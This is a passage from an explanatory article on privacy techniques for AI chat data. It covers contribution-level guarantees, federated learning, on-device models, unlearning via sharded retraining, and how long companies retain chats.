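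The guarantee also depends on what the developer counts as one contribution. If it protects each chat separately, a person with 100 similar chats gets much weaker protection. If it protects each user, it doesn't fully protect a father whose three children all mention his illness in their chats.

### Training on the user's own device

A developer can avoid collecting chats by sending the model to people's phones or computers. Each device trains the model on its owner's data and returns only the changes, which the developer averages. Google has used this method, called federated learning, to improve the suggestions on its phone keyboard.

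The model has to fit on the device. Privacy Filter has 1.5 billion parameters, which take up about 3 gigabytes at two bytes each, and it can run on a laptop. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters would need 350 gigabytes before any training began. The changes each device sends back can also reveal something about the data, so developers often encrypt them or add noise. And since nobody at the company can read the chats, it's harder to find out why a model has started to misbehave. Meta's researchers could work out that their chatbot's habit of saying goodbye came from the replies that had received hearts, but this would have been harder if those replies had stayed on millions of phones.

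Some products don't train on users' data at all. King and colleagues give Apple's AI systems as an example, along with open models that people can run on their own computers. Users get strong privacy, but the developer can't learn from the corrections users make.

### Making a model forget

Unlearning means removing the influence of particular data from a trained model. The surest way is to retrain the model without that data, but this is far too expensive to do for every removal request.

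A developer can reduce the computation needed for retraining by dividing the data into, for example, 20 parts, training a separate model on each, and combining their answers. To remove one user's data, the developer retrains only the model that was trained on it, which takes about a twentieth of the computation. But each model learns from less data, so the combined answers may be worse, and the developer has to run 20 models. The saving also shrinks as requests accumulate, because ten random requests would affect eight of the 20 models on average, and 100 would affect nearly all.

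A related method lets the owner of a dataset decide whether a model may draw on it. King and colleagues mention language models from the Allen Institute for AI that work this way. The method could suit a hospital or a publisher better than millions of individual users who each have a few chats.

Methods that need less computation adjust the finished model until it stops producing the unwanted text. They are difficult to verify because a model that no longer answers one question may still reveal the information when somebody words the question differently. Researchers have also recovered supposedly removed material with a little further training. These methods may reduce the chance of an accidental disclosure, but a company that relies on them can't promise a user that their data is gone.

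OpenAI's agents had access to the 53 stored images themselves, so neither unlearning nor noise during training would have kept them private. For that kind of leak, how much data a company keeps and for how long matters more. Google stores Gemini's temporary chats for three days and OpenAI stores ChatGPT's for 30, and neither company trains on them. Anthropic may keep a chat for five years if the user allows training, so the chat could be exposed to leaks for about 60 times as long as under a 30-day limit.
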